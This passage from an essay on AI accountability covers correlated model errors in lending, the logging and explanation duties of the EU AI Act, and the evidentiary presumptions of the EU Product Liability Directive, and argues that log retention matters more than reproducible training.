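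Supporters of premise 5 can reply that a loan officer's mistakes affect a few hundred people, while one model's mistakes can recur in millions of cases. If ten loan officers at different banks each have an independent 10% chance of wrongly refusing a particular applicant, the chance that all ten refuse is one in ten billion. If all ten banks use the same model, and it has a 10% chance of wrongly refusing the applicant, the chance of ten refusals is 10%.

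Creel and Hellman argue that arbitrary decisions are not usually a moral problem in themselves, but become one when they shut the same person out of many opportunities. They add that even different algorithms can have this effect if they rely on the same data.

This is a good reason to hold a widely used model to a higher standard than a single employee. It is a much weaker reason to require that someone be able to recreate the model, because repeating the training exactly would produce the same mistakes. Finding those mistakes requires testing the finished model and recording who uses it. Scale makes them easier to find, since a bias that can't be seen in one officer's 200 decisions may be obvious in a model's two million.

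Chance in training may even reduce the harm. If each of the ten banks trained its own model, the models would probably disagree about some borderline applicants, so fewer people would be refused by all ten. Models trained on the same data would still make many of the same mistakes, so they would not be as independent as ten loan officers.

### Records under the EU AI Act

European Union law also relies on records and liability. The AI Act of 2024 classifies some uses of AI as high-risk, including most credit scoring and the selection of job applicants. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the systems work. The provider, which develops the system or markets it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it, must keep any logs they control for at least six months, unless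 other law provides otherwise.

Providers must also document how they designed, trained and tested the system and what data they used, and keep that documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer relies on certain high-risk systems to make a decision that significantly affects them. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

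An amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the duties on high-risk systems, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety rules.

Under these rules, a bank would have to describe how its model was trained. It would not have to record the random seed, use deterministic arithmetic or show that it could repeat the training run.

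### Liability without knowing the cause

The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers liable for damage caused by defective products, including software and AI systems, even if the manufacturers were not negligent. It applies to products marketed after 9 December 2026, while the 1985 rules continue to cover older ones. The damage it covers includes death, injury, harm to property and the loss of private data, so someone injured by a self-driving car could seek compensation under it, but an applicant who was merely refused a loan could not.

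Claimants must normally prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused the damage. If they present enough evidence to make the claim plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence it holds. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court must protect trade secrets.

The directive also tells courts to presume some of these facts unless the manufacturer disproves them:

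| What the court presumes | When |
|---|---|
| The product was defective | The manufacturer fails to disclose evidence as ordered; the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of damage; or an obvious malfunction caused the damage during reasonably foreseeable use |
| The defect caused the damage | The product was defective, and the damage is of a kind that typically results from such a defect |
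| Either or both | Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, particularly because of technical complexity, and the claimant shows that the defect, the causal link or both are likely |

Suppose a car's steering model makes it swerve and injure a pedestrian, and the manufacturer can't recreate the model because it has no record of the training seed. The pedestrian doesn't have to explain how training produced the fault. If complexity makes the defect or its cause excessively difficult to prove, she may need to show only that it is likely. The manufacturer then has to disprove it, which will be harder if its records are incomplete. But the manufacturer's duty to disclose covers only evidence it has, so it doesn't breach that duty by failing to produce a seed it never recorded.

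These presumptions address part of the problem Karnow raised in 1996, that injured people might be unable to trace a program's behaviour to a negligent human. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* also favours strict liability, which requires no proof of fault, because it shifts the burden of bad luck from victims to those best able to prevent the harm.

Neither the AI Act nor the directive requires anyone to be able to recreate a model. For many people, the six-month minimum for keeping logs is likely to be a bigger obstacle than a missing random seed. If a rejected job applicant complains after a year, the employer may have lawfully deleted the record of how its system assessed her, and retraining the model would not restore that record.
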